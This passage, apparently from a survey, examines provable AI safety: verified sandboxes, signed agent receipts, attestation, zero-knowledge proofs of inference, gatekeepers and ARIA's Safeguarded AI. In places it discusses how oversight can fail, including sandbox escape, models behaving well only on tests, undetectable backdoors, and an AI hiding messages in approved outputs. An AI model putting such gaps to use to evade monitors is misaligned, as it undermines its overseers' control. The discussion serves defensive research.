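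The sandboxes where agents run code are also a good target. *SafeJIT* (2026) is a small JavaScript engine that AI agents wrote and verified under the guidance of one researcher. It generates machine code while a program runs to make the program faster, and a mistake in that code can let a hostile program take over the computer. The theorem covers all the machine code the engine can produce, and states that the engine never crashes on any input, on RISC-V or x86, in a model of a Linux process. This closes off a common way of breaking out of the sandbox, but a program could still send a stolen file over the network without causing a crash. To confine the program, the sandbox also needs rules about what the program may access, such as those that seL4 enforced on the helicopter.

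A third use is to require a proof with each untrusted program. Linux lets users load small programs, written in a format called BPF, into the core of the operating system, where a fault could stop the whole machine. *Keel* (2026) is a checker for proofs that accompany such programs, and its developers have proved it sound. They then ran it on about 64 million deliberately damaged proof certificates, and it never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The developers say that this adds nothing to the proof, but it does test components that the proof assumes are correct, such as the compiler. The same arrangement would suit code written by an untrusted AI system, as long as people outside the system decide what the certificate must prove.

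All of this makes it harder for a model, or someone who has hijacked it, to get around the limits people have set. That matters a lot now that AI systems are very good at finding and exploiting bugs, and it is the part of provable safety with the best results. But it doesn't affect which of the permitted actions a model chooses. Someone could prove that the software running a neural network computes exactly what the weights determine, and the model could still give dangerous advice.

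## Cryptographic proof of what an AI system did

Even a complete proof about the software that runs a model would not show a customer whether that software, or that model, produced a given reply. The customer sees only the reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as answering with a smaller model, rounding the weights more coarsely or reusing an answer to a similar question. Cryptographic tools can produce evidence about what happened on the provider's machines, but each proves only a narrow statement.

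### Commitments and logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called a digest. The digest from SHA-256, a common hash function, is 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest, and finding a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A developer who publishes a file's digest therefore can't later pass off a different file as the original.

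A digest can still give away a file that is easy to guess. If a company publishes the digest of either "approved" or "refused", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. A commitment prevents this by adding a long random number r to the message m:

c = H(r, m)

The company publishes c now and can open the commitment later by revealing r and m. Until then, nobody can learn anything useful about m from c, and the company can't change m. For large amounts of data, a Merkle tree hashes the pieces in pairs, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, until one digest remains. Proving that one piece out of a million belongs to the commitment takes about 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

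An append-only log links its entries in a chain, with each digest covering the one before it. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between AI agents, points out that altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. But the log's owner can repair the chain by recomputing all the later digests, or drop the latest entries without breaking it. The chain is therefore evidence only if an outsider holds a recent digest. It then proves that the entries up to that digest have not changed since the outsider received it, but not that they were true when the owner wrote them.

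### Signed action receipts

A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact message. To conclude that a particular company authorised the act, one also has to assume that nobody stole the key.

Several 2026 designs produce signed receipts for an agent's actions. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) requires each receipt to record the tool and its parameters, the time, the person the agent acts for, the decision and the access rule behind it, any human approval, and the outcome. With such a receipt, the shop in the earlier example could show a year later which rule allowed the $120 refund and whether the payment went through.

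The value of a signed record depends heavily on who signs it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) surveys existing designs. In one, a program between the agent and its tools signs on behalf of whoever runs that program. In another, the operator controls the signing component and the agent holds no keys. Both designs help an operator keep track of its own agents, but they are much less useful to a customer in a dispute with the operator. As Song says of signed receipts generally, the signer is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. *Notarized Agents* proposes that the receiving service sign instead. A bank has less reason than the agent's operator to misreport a payment, although the two could collude.

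*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a receipt with two signatures. The agent signs the proposed action and its evaluation, and the checking service then signs the whole receipt, including the agent's signature. The receipt identifies the exact version of every rule that applied, so an auditor can rerun the decision and check that the result is the same. This improves on an ordinary log, which records what happened but not why the system allowed it. The auditor can find out that the service misapplied a rule, but the check doesn't reveal whether the rule itself was bad. Kaul and colleagues have published a benchmark design but no results yet.

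Someone could also try to use one approval twice. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, separate the record of a decision from a single-use permission to act on it. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permission at once, and exactly one succeeded. Wu and colleagues note that even when a record is valid, the evidence behind the decision may be false, and the action may not have been carried out as approved.

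### Attestation from secure hardware

A signed log looks just as valid after someone swaps the model for a cheaper one or turns off a safety filter, because the system being checked also produces the log. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes this problem and a remedy, which is to pair the log with attestation. Attestation is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which software is running on a machine. A typical attestation exchange has four steps.

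1. The chip's manufacturer builds a private key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads.
3. A user sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the digests.
4. The user checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the digests with those of the expected software.

The random number shows that the report is new. Without it, an operator could change the software and keep sending an old report. The gap named in the paper's title concerns this check.

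Attestation proves that a genuine chip measured a particular piece of software when it loaded. The software may still have bugs, and the measurement stays the same if an attacker takes over the software afterwards. To identify a model, the measurement must also cover the model's weights. Companies already use attestation in production, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives Google's Private AI Compute as an example.

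### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Running a model to get an answer is called inference. A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a provider show, without revealing the weights W, that it knows weights and a random number r for which

c = Commit(r, W) and f(W, x) = y

Here c is the published commitment, x is the user's input, y is the reply and f is the network's calculation. In words, the committed model gave this reply to this input.

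*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how such proofs work. The prover writes the calculation as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. For steps that are awkward to write this way, the prover uses a table of permitted input and output pairs. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding up its terms.

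Suppose the prover claims that g(x, y) = 1 + x + 2xy adds up to 8 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the cases for y but leaves x open, and sends p(x) = 2 + 4x. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 2 + 6 = 8.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5, and computes p(5) = 22. The prover sends q(y) = g(5, y) = 6 + 10y. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 6 + 16 = 22.
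3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3, and computes q(3) = 36. It then checks that g(5, 3) is also 36.

A prover who claimed that the sum was 9 would have to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless the verifier picks that point, the prover has another false claim to defend in step 2, and step 3 exposes it. The verifier picks from 2¹²⁸ possible values, so it is extremely unlikely to pick that one. A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. In a proof about a network, the prover answers the last question by opening its commitments at a single point. Random masks hide the weights. A hash of the prover's messages can replace the verifier's random choices, so that the whole proof fits in one file.

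### An audit from commitment to use

The most developed system of this kind is FlashProve, an open-source prototype that Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced in November 2026. Auditors could use such a system.

1. The developer finishes training, commits to the model and publishes c in a public log. With FlashProve this takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.
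2. An evaluator chooses test questions after the developer has published c. The developer returns each answer with a proof, and the evaluator checks the proof against c. The developer therefore can't have a more cautious model sit the test.
3. The evaluator signs a report, for example that the model with commitment c refused 490 of 500 dangerous requests, and adds it to the log.
4. Months later, a user sends a question with a random number and gets back an answer and a proof. The user's software checks the proof against c and looks for a signed report that names the same c.

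If every check succeeds, the model that answered is the one the evaluator tested. A developer who altered the weights after the test could not produce a valid proof for c. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves each of a model's layers separately, also compares the commitment with the announced model. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed earlier how to combine proofs over a whole test set into a certificate that a model with secret weights reached a stated score.

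The commitment has to cover more than the weights. Many providers put hidden instructions in front of the user's question, and a developer could delete a safety instruction after the test without changing the weights. Song's design therefore also commits to the hidden instructions, the number formats and the rule for choosing each word. No commitment can close the audit's other gaps. A model may behave well only on questions that look like tests, and an undetectable backdoor would be in both the tested model and the deployed one.

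Participants at a 2026 workshop gave this use considerable attention, and the report *AViD Workshop 2026* describes it as technically feasible and commercially useful. Developers have reason to want it because it would reveal tampering by insiders. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, adds that it would also help customers of routing services, who pay for one model and may get another.

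### The cost of proof and of secure hardware

Proofs for large models have become much faster. The table uses figures that Xia and colleagues and Pogorelec report.

| System | Model | Parameters | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 2.6 | under 200 kB | one A100 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 53 | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | one H100 |
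| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 110 | 18.78 MB | one H100 |

The systems differ in hardware, security level and length of input, so small differences in their results mean little. Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). *Sable* (2026) therefore divides proving time by the number of active parameters and tokens, which gives 0.56 trillionths of a second for FlashProve and 30.2 for zkLLM. FlashProve is about fifty times faster by this measure, partly because it ran on a newer chip. The only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin, while FlashProve needs about nine seconds.

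Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, but making one takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. *Beyond Training*, a review from September 2026, found that none of four vendors offered such proofs and rated the method as still needing research. Training is even slower to prove. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of fine-tuning a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving ten thousand steps would take at least two weeks.

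Secure hardware adds far less overhead. Song puts the overhead of an H100's secure mode at 2.9 to 15.4 percent. But unlike a zero-knowledge proof, secure hardware requires the user to trust the manufacturer's keys and the chip's internal software, and to assume that nobody can extract secrets from the chip by measuring its behaviour. That is a lot to assume when the provider under suspicion has physical possession of the chip. Song also notes that the method works only on particular GPUs, and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

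Spot checks can reduce the cost of proofs to a similar level. If a proof costs 80 times as much as a reply, proving one reply in a thousand adds 8 percent. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5 percent of its replies. The chance that 100 randomly chosen replies are all genuine is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent, so the checks would almost certainly catch the substitution. This works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which replies it will have to prove. Spot checking seems the most practical use of current proof systems, perhaps with attestation for the remaining replies.

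Other designs check only part of the calculation behind each reply. Song's proves randomly chosen pieces, and at its default settings a provider can skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as switching models, affects nearly every piece. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampling to a 70-billion-parameter model, though only in a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small part of it for checking, whereas zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. But the revealed part includes some of the weights, so a developer who wants to keep all of them secret can't use this method.

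Song points out that full proofs also require a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while providers normally serve one that uses rounded decimals. The two versions' outputs can diverge over a long reply, and an honest provider then cannot prove the reply it served. An evaluator should therefore test the version whose outputs the provider can prove.

### Applying a secret rule consistently

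The idea of proving that someone followed a hidden procedure was applied to law before it was applied to language models. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues asked how a government could show that it decides cases by a fixed rule when publishing the rule would defeat its purpose. For example, if a tax authority revealed how it selects returns for audit, evaders would know what to avoid.

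In one scheme, a tax authority commits to its audit rule before it makes any decisions. For each taxpayer, it then publishes commitments to the data and the result, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule produces that result from that data. A taxpayer facing an audit can verify that the authority fixed the rule beforehand and used the same one for everybody, without learning the rule itself. If a rule involves chance, as in a visa lottery, an authority also needs a random number that it could not choose. It can commit to a secret number and later combine it with public dice rolls.

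Kroll and colleagues call the resulting guarantee procedural regularity. A rule that selected everyone in one district would still satisfy it, so someone with the right to see the rule must judge whether it is lawful. The commitment helps here too, because a court can order the authority to open it and know that the rule revealed is the one actually used.

Similarly, in the earlier example of forged invoices, good agent receipts would establish that the agent made the five payments, which access rule permitted them and whether a manager's key was used to approve them. A court would still have to decide who should answer for the loss, and perhaps also whether the manager signed willingly or a thief had the key.

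Linking a key to a person also depends on institutions. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity layer in China in which signatures tie an action to an agent and credentials tie the agent to a person. It acknowledges that when an agent causes harm outside the system, investigators have only conventional evidence. Receipts should still make investigations much quicker, because the parties no longer have to argue about what the log originally contained.

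### Assumptions about hard problems

Cryptographic proofs depend on assumptions that certain calculations are too hard for anyone to carry out. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, include this in their guarantee for an agent whose permissions have a fixed digest, which anyone can check when the agent starts. The chance that the agent ever exceeds its permissions is at most

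δ(checker) + δ(implementation) + δ(hash)

These terms bound the chances that the checker misjudges an action, that someone bypasses the software, and that someone substitutes other permissions with the same digest. As far as anyone knows, a good hash function makes the last of these chances negligible.

In November 2026, the qualification "as far as anyone knows" became important for lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on results found by one of its models. As The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. A typical quasi-polynomial running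 time is n raised to the power log₂ n, which for n = 1,000 is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for an exponential running time of 2ⁿ.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-DSA, the US standard for lattice-based signatures, or the related encryption standard ML-KEM. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises moving to lattice-based systems. No receipt has become worthless, but hardness assumptions rest on people having failed so far to find an efficient attack, and AI models are now helping them search for one.

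Most receipts do not yet use lattices. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* accepts three kinds of signature, and a large quantum computer could forge all of them. A forger could produce a receipt dated 2026 with a valid signature. Logs offer some protection, because quantum computers threaten hash functions much less than these signatures. If outsiders hold the log's digest from 2026, the forger can't insert a new receipt into that year's entries.

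### The gaps in SP1

Mistakes in software are a more immediate danger than advances in mathematics. SP1 Hypercube, made by the company Succinct, is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system for proving that an ordinary program ran correctly. It represents each processor instruction as a set of equations and accepts a run if the numbers recorded at every step satisfy them. Someone could prove a run that never happened if the equations are too loose, and an honest user can't prove a real one if they are too strict.

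In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify 62 instructions against the official RISC-V specification. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) counts complete and correct proofs for 51.

A standard set of processor tests exposed the first problem, in an instruction called JALR that jumps to another part of the program. The processor should add two numbers to get an address and then set its last binary digit to 0. SP1 left out the second step. If the sum was 1,001, the program should have jumped to 1,000, but SP1 kept 1,001, which is not a multiple of 4, and so could not prove the run. The theorem about JALR was true, but it assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, which excluded this case.

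Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and compare them with the specification. One theorem required the same number to be both 0 and 1, so it proved nothing. Four theorems meant to cover loading two or four bytes from memory instead described loading one byte. Those four and two others had unfinished proofs, and three instructions had no theorem. Each of the 51 sound theorems covers only a single step. Succinct had said openly that it assumed, without proof, that the steps fit together and that memory stays consistent between them.

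None of these findings showed a way to prove a false run, and Succinct fixed JALR in its next release. The public claim was more flawed than the product. But a user relying on the announcement could not have known that without ordinary tests and a review of the theorem statements.

FlashProve's developers make a more modest claim. Pogorelec reports that they do not promise that their paper, Lean proofs and running code all describe the same system. They supply a slow verifier written in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. The program that makes the proofs has not been formally verified. An error in that program should not make a sound verifier accept a false proof, but it could leak the weights.

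### Missing records and harmful answers

An agent that acts outside the recorded channels leaves no record to verify. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines non-repudiation for agents as a requirement that every action of a specified kind have an entry that nobody can later deny or alter. A hash chain can protect the entries, but ensuring that every such action gets one requires a monitor through which all actions must pass. Proofs of inference have the same limitation. Constantin suggests that regulators could use them to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. Regulators could confirm this for the replies they examined, but the provider might be running something else on the same chips at other times.

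Integrity is also different from safety. If a committed model recommends a fatal dose, the provider can prove cryptographically that the model recommended it. The proof may help the patient's family in court, because the provider can't blame a different model or a hacker, but it would not have protected the patient. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) observes that signatures and logs cannot show in advance that an action will be safe, and proposes that selected actions carry a proof that they satisfy a stated condition. For a dose, the condition might be a maximum number of milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A doctor would still have to choose the maximum, and someone would have to weigh the patient.

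## The argument for requiring proof of safe outcomes

If a proof that a drug dose is below a stated limit is supplied before anyone gives the drug, it is evidence about what an AI system will do, not what it did. Tegmark and Omohundro want to make such proofs compulsory for powerful AI systems and for the machines that could turn their output into harm. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and release it by drone. Under the proposal, none of the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser or the drone could operate without a proof of safety.

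### The "only path"

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Testing misses some flaws, and an AI system more capable than its overseers will find and exploit them.
2. No system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.
3. AI can find the proofs and a simple program can check them, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.
4. Therefore people can control only those systems that come with a safety proof.

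No intelligence can do what has been proved impossible, and checking a proof takes little computation. These are reasons to think that proof would work, but they don't rule out other methods. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only way must rest on the claim that a capable system will find whatever flaws remain, and on their later remark that only mathematical proof provides absolutely trustworthy information.

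They support the claim about flaws with Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in every situation where the assumptions hold. Since a computer has finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may well find that way.

The theorem shows less than this. If no proof exists, the theorem guarantees a violation in some situation that fits the assumptions, which may not be the actual one. One assumption in the thermostat proof is that the heater adds at most 2 degrees a minute. If the real heater never adds more than 1, the room never gets above 21 degrees, but no proof of a 21-degree limit exists, because the assumptions also allow a stronger heater. Someone who measured the heater could add the result to the assumptions and prove the limit.

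A proof can also exist without anyone having found it. A device with a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. In principle, checking them all would prove any true property of the device, but nobody could ever do it. In a comment on a later debate, Omohundro makes the more modest claim that a complex system without a safety proof is very likely to be unsafe. This is a reasonable generalisation from experience, given the hundreds of bugs that Claude found in libraries people had been testing for years, but it does not follow from Gödel.

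Finally, a flaw can exist without anyone being able to find it. A lucky guess can open any lock that uses a 256-bit key, so nobody can prove that guessing never works. But there are about 10⁷⁷ keys, so blind guessing is impractical however intelligent the attacker is. Tegmark and Omohundro's own design relies on such keys, because its devices check cryptographic signatures before acting. These signatures depend on unproved hardness assumptions, so even this design would not rest entirely on proof.

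The remark about trustworthy information has a similar weakness. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that an adversary can fake evidence but not a valid proof of a false theorem. But a proof about a physical machine depends on premises that people check with sensors and inspections, and an adversary can fake those results too. Tegmark and Omohundro are aware of this difficulty and list trustworthy sensors and tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

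The strength of the paper's claim also varies. The approach is "the only path to controllable AGI" in the title, "likely the only way to avoid existential risk" in the argument, and something that "may be the only guaranteed solution" in the conclusion. If a guarantee means a proof, the conclusion's claim is close to true by definition. The claim about existential risk is the one that would justify requiring proof everywhere, but the argument does not establish it. The argument does give a good reason to ask for more than passed tests when a capable adversary is looking for flaws and a single failure would be intolerable.

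### Guaranteed safe AI

A year later both men co-wrote the more cautious *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and others. They accept that their approach may not be the only way to get a quantitative guarantee. Someone might instead extract a readable decision procedure from a neural network and prove things about it directly. They suspect that this would often be harder, because a good strategy can be much more complex than the rules it works within, as in chess.

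By their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three conditions:

- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier establishes, with a stated strength, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much.

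In a typical case the guarantee has the form

Pr(harm, according to E) ≤ ε

where E is the world model and ε is the accepted risk. An ordinary proof that harm never occurs is the case ε = 0. The world model is needed because the specification is about outcomes. Without one, a verifier can establish that a recommended dose is below 50 milligrams, but not that the patient is unlikely to be harmed by it.

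The proposal covers a wide range of verifiers, which Dalrymple and colleagues place on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative assurance |
| 1–2 | Runs a set of tests, ad hoc at level 1 and standardised at level 2 |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more cases |
| 4–5 | Hunts for failures by adapting each input to earlier results, at level 5 also using the system's internal state |
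| 6–7 | Samples so that it would cover every possibility if it ran forever, at level 7 concentrating on likely failures |
| 8 | Does the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does so with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider a guarantee strong only at level 8 or above. Suppose an AI system schedules power stations, and a verifier samples possible patterns of demand without finding one that causes a blackout. At level 6, the verifier may have missed a whole class of patterns, and nobody knows how likely those are. At level 8, a formula might show that the patterns not yet covered have a total probability of at most 0.1 percent. Even if every one of them caused a blackout, the risk would be no more than 0.1 percent. Level 10 adds little to a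 formal proof that a small program can check.

### A gatekeeper for a self-driving car

The definition does not specify how the AI works or whether the verifier examines the whole system or one output at a time. This is an advantage because nobody can yet verify the largest neural networks. The AI can submit an answer or plan with a proof that the proposal meets the specification, and a gatekeeper releases it only if the proof is valid.

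Dalrymple and colleagues give a self-driving car as one example. The specification is a ranked set of rules about collisions, traffic law and good driving. The world model describes the road, the weather, the car's own parts and the behaviour of other people. Neural networks do the driving, while a monitor checks that conditions match the world model and a simpler backup system can take over.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that makes the proof much easier. The gatekeeper only has to show that after the next short step, the backup could still bring the car to safety, not that the network's driving is safe for the whole journey.

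Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the backup can slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second. With d for the distance to an obstacle, v for the speed and b for the braking rate, the car can stop in time if

d ≥ v²/2b

At this speed it needs 400/10 = 40 metres. A lorry is standing 55 metres ahead.

1. The network proposes to hold its speed for half a second. That would leave 45 metres, which is enough, so the gatekeeper releases the plan.
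2. The network proposes the same again. That would leave 35 metres, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan. The backup brakes at once, and the car stops 5 metres short of the lorry.

The inequality is an invariant because the gatekeeper rejects any step that would break it and the backup maintains it by braking. The proof does not depend on how the network behaves, so nothing the network proposes can make the vehicle hit the lorry.

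The proof still depends on the braking rate. On ice that cuts the rate to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres to stop and hits the lorry. This is why the design includes a monitor, which could detect the poor grip and slow the car before any lorry came into view. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing researcher and critic of the approach, commented that monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Monitoring is useful because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, though Hatfield-Dodds is right that the word "guarantee" suggests more. A parked lorry is also about the easiest obstacle to model. For a child at the roadside, the model has to include a limit on how suddenly the child might run out, and a cautious limit could keep the car at walking pace.

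An AI system could also hide a message in an approved output. If a thousand delivery schedules satisfy the specification, the choice among them can carry about ten bits of information. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that only one solution satisfies the specification. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where that is too strict, the designers could limit the number of acceptable solutions instead.

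### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is a similar approach, but it relies on estimates of harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that only predicts how likely statements are to be true. Its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, which is meant to keep it from acquiring goals. Separate code takes any actions, and a guardrail blocks those that would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system did nothing. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes a software patch, and the system deploys it only if the predicted harms and benefits meet preset thresholds.

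Under the main theorem, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that score equally well on the training objective, before training favours any of them. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but do not measure them. They also judge danger by what the available data support, so they do not count hazards that the data do not reveal. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions. The predictions approach the right probabilities only as computing power grows, so the method is closest to level 6 on the scale of verifiers.

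### Too late or too limited

A safe system does little good if everyone uses a more capable one without a safety proof. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Restricting AI to tools that answer questions would not last either, because anyone can put a tool in a loop, ask it what to do next and carry out the answer.

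Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace deployed neural networks with verified programs, and they expect no loss of performance. They think networks are special because they learn easily, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as fast. But the programs that researchers have extracted so far are small, and nobody has shown that a language model's abilities can be reduced to ordinary code.

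The objection is weaker against gatekeepers, because they leave the neural network in place. But they work only where somebody can write the specification and the world model. Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, since natural language is too open-ended, and recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems that people understand well. A commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work this covers. Nobody in the discussion gave a figure, but Ammann replied that many narrow applications could add up to a broad one.

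Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, and general AI when they argue that it is important. This seems fair, since a verified grid controller does not control a general-purpose model running somewhere else. Ammann answers that the controller makes the grid harder for that model, or for a criminal using it, to attack. That is a good reason to build one, but it would help protect society from uncontrolled AI without providing a way to control it.

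Dickson warned in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the method will arrive too late if it needs superintelligent help with modelling and specification. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly worried that an AI able to turn all its knowledge into code might already have to be as capable as the systems they wanted to make safe. Ammann expected ordinary AI assistants to be enough, since they could suggest changes to a model or find cases that its authors had overlooked. AI-written proofs have since advanced faster than almost anyone expected, so the worry now mainly concerns the models and specifications.

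Dalrymple and colleagues add that developers bear much of the cost only once. They have to repeat safety tests for every new AI system, but they can reuse a specification and a world model for many systems. The braking check, for example, would work unchanged with next year's driving network. Reuse weakens the incentive to skimp on safety, but a company that skips the whole process still saves the initial cost.

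Tegmark and Omohundro propose a legal requirement for proof of safety. They compare it to drug approval, except that hardware would enforce it by refusing to run code without a proof. If every maker of powerful chips had to comply, nobody could gain by leaving the proof out. Making them all comply would take worldwide agreement, and the people behind the best-funded attempt to build support for gatekeepers have given up on reaching one soon.

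### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, set up that attempt in 2024. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024) challenged three sceptical claims: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that training AI to meet such a specification would not be worthwhile, and that nobody would use the result. The programme had a separate track for each claim.

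- The tooling track would build a language for world models and specifications, with a program to check proofs.
- The machine-learning track would train a controller for some complex system, in simulation, with proven limits on its risk and better performance than uncertified rivals.
- The applications track would get an organisation to use such a system in earnest, for instance to balance an electricity grid or plan clinical trials.

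The larger aim was a political agreement among rival powers to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. Dalrymple reasoned that they could agree to this if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and still delivered more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI. In the accompanying model, people currently expected 30 years and 3 percent, which made cooperation unattractive. A successful programme would shift their expectations to about 13 years and 6 percent, and each side would then do best to cooperate as long as the others did. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but they show how much depended on a convincing demonstration.

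In November 2025, ARIA stopped the machine-learning track shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded expectations. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because many of the abilities it was meant to develop would soon arrive "by default". Dalrymple had already thought that no applicant would probably be selected.

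ARIA later also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems such as grids. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. But according to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A safer form of access offers less protection if anyone can get the same dangerous abilities elsewhere.

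In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the programme's change of course. The first is that AI had progressed faster than expected, so the £18 million intended for machine learning went to the tooling track. The second is that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. Ammann has also taken over from Dalrymple as director.

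The programme, now worth £59 million, is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and verify software, and applying them first to cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

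Faster progress supports the "only path" argument's premise that AI can find the proofs, but the loss of hope for a consensus counts against its legal requirement, without which people can go on deploying systems that have no proof. Neither reason is evidence that gatekeepers do not work. However, the cancelled track was also the programme's planned test of the competitiveness objection, so ARIA has no result on whether a certified controller can beat an uncertified one at a task of that size. Some earlier work on physical systems continues, including a project on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

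The programme runs until the end of 2027. One of its open questions, according to Ammann, is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The tools are designed so that nobody has to trust the agents blindly, but how much useful work the agents do still depends on their reliability.

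## Writing a formal specification of harm

However good ARIA's tools become at producing proofs, people still have to state what to prove. A verifier can't check a limit on the probability of harm until somebody defines "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if people managed to write it. The examples in the table concern a system that advises patients about painkillers.

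| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The system gives whatever advice it produces |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | Doctors read some replies and decide whether they seem safe |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | "Never recommend a dangerous dose" |
| 3 | A hand-written formula for a limited property | No recommended dose of paracetamol exceeds 4 grams a day |
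| 4 | A formula in which neural networks supply some of the concepts | The limit is lower if a classifier detects signs of liver disease |
| 5 | A formula built from AI-written parts, all audited by people | Pharmacists check AI-drafted limits for thousands of drug combinations |
| 6 | A hand-written formula for a comprehensive property | Experts write out a full definition of harm to a patient |
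| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | No example exists |

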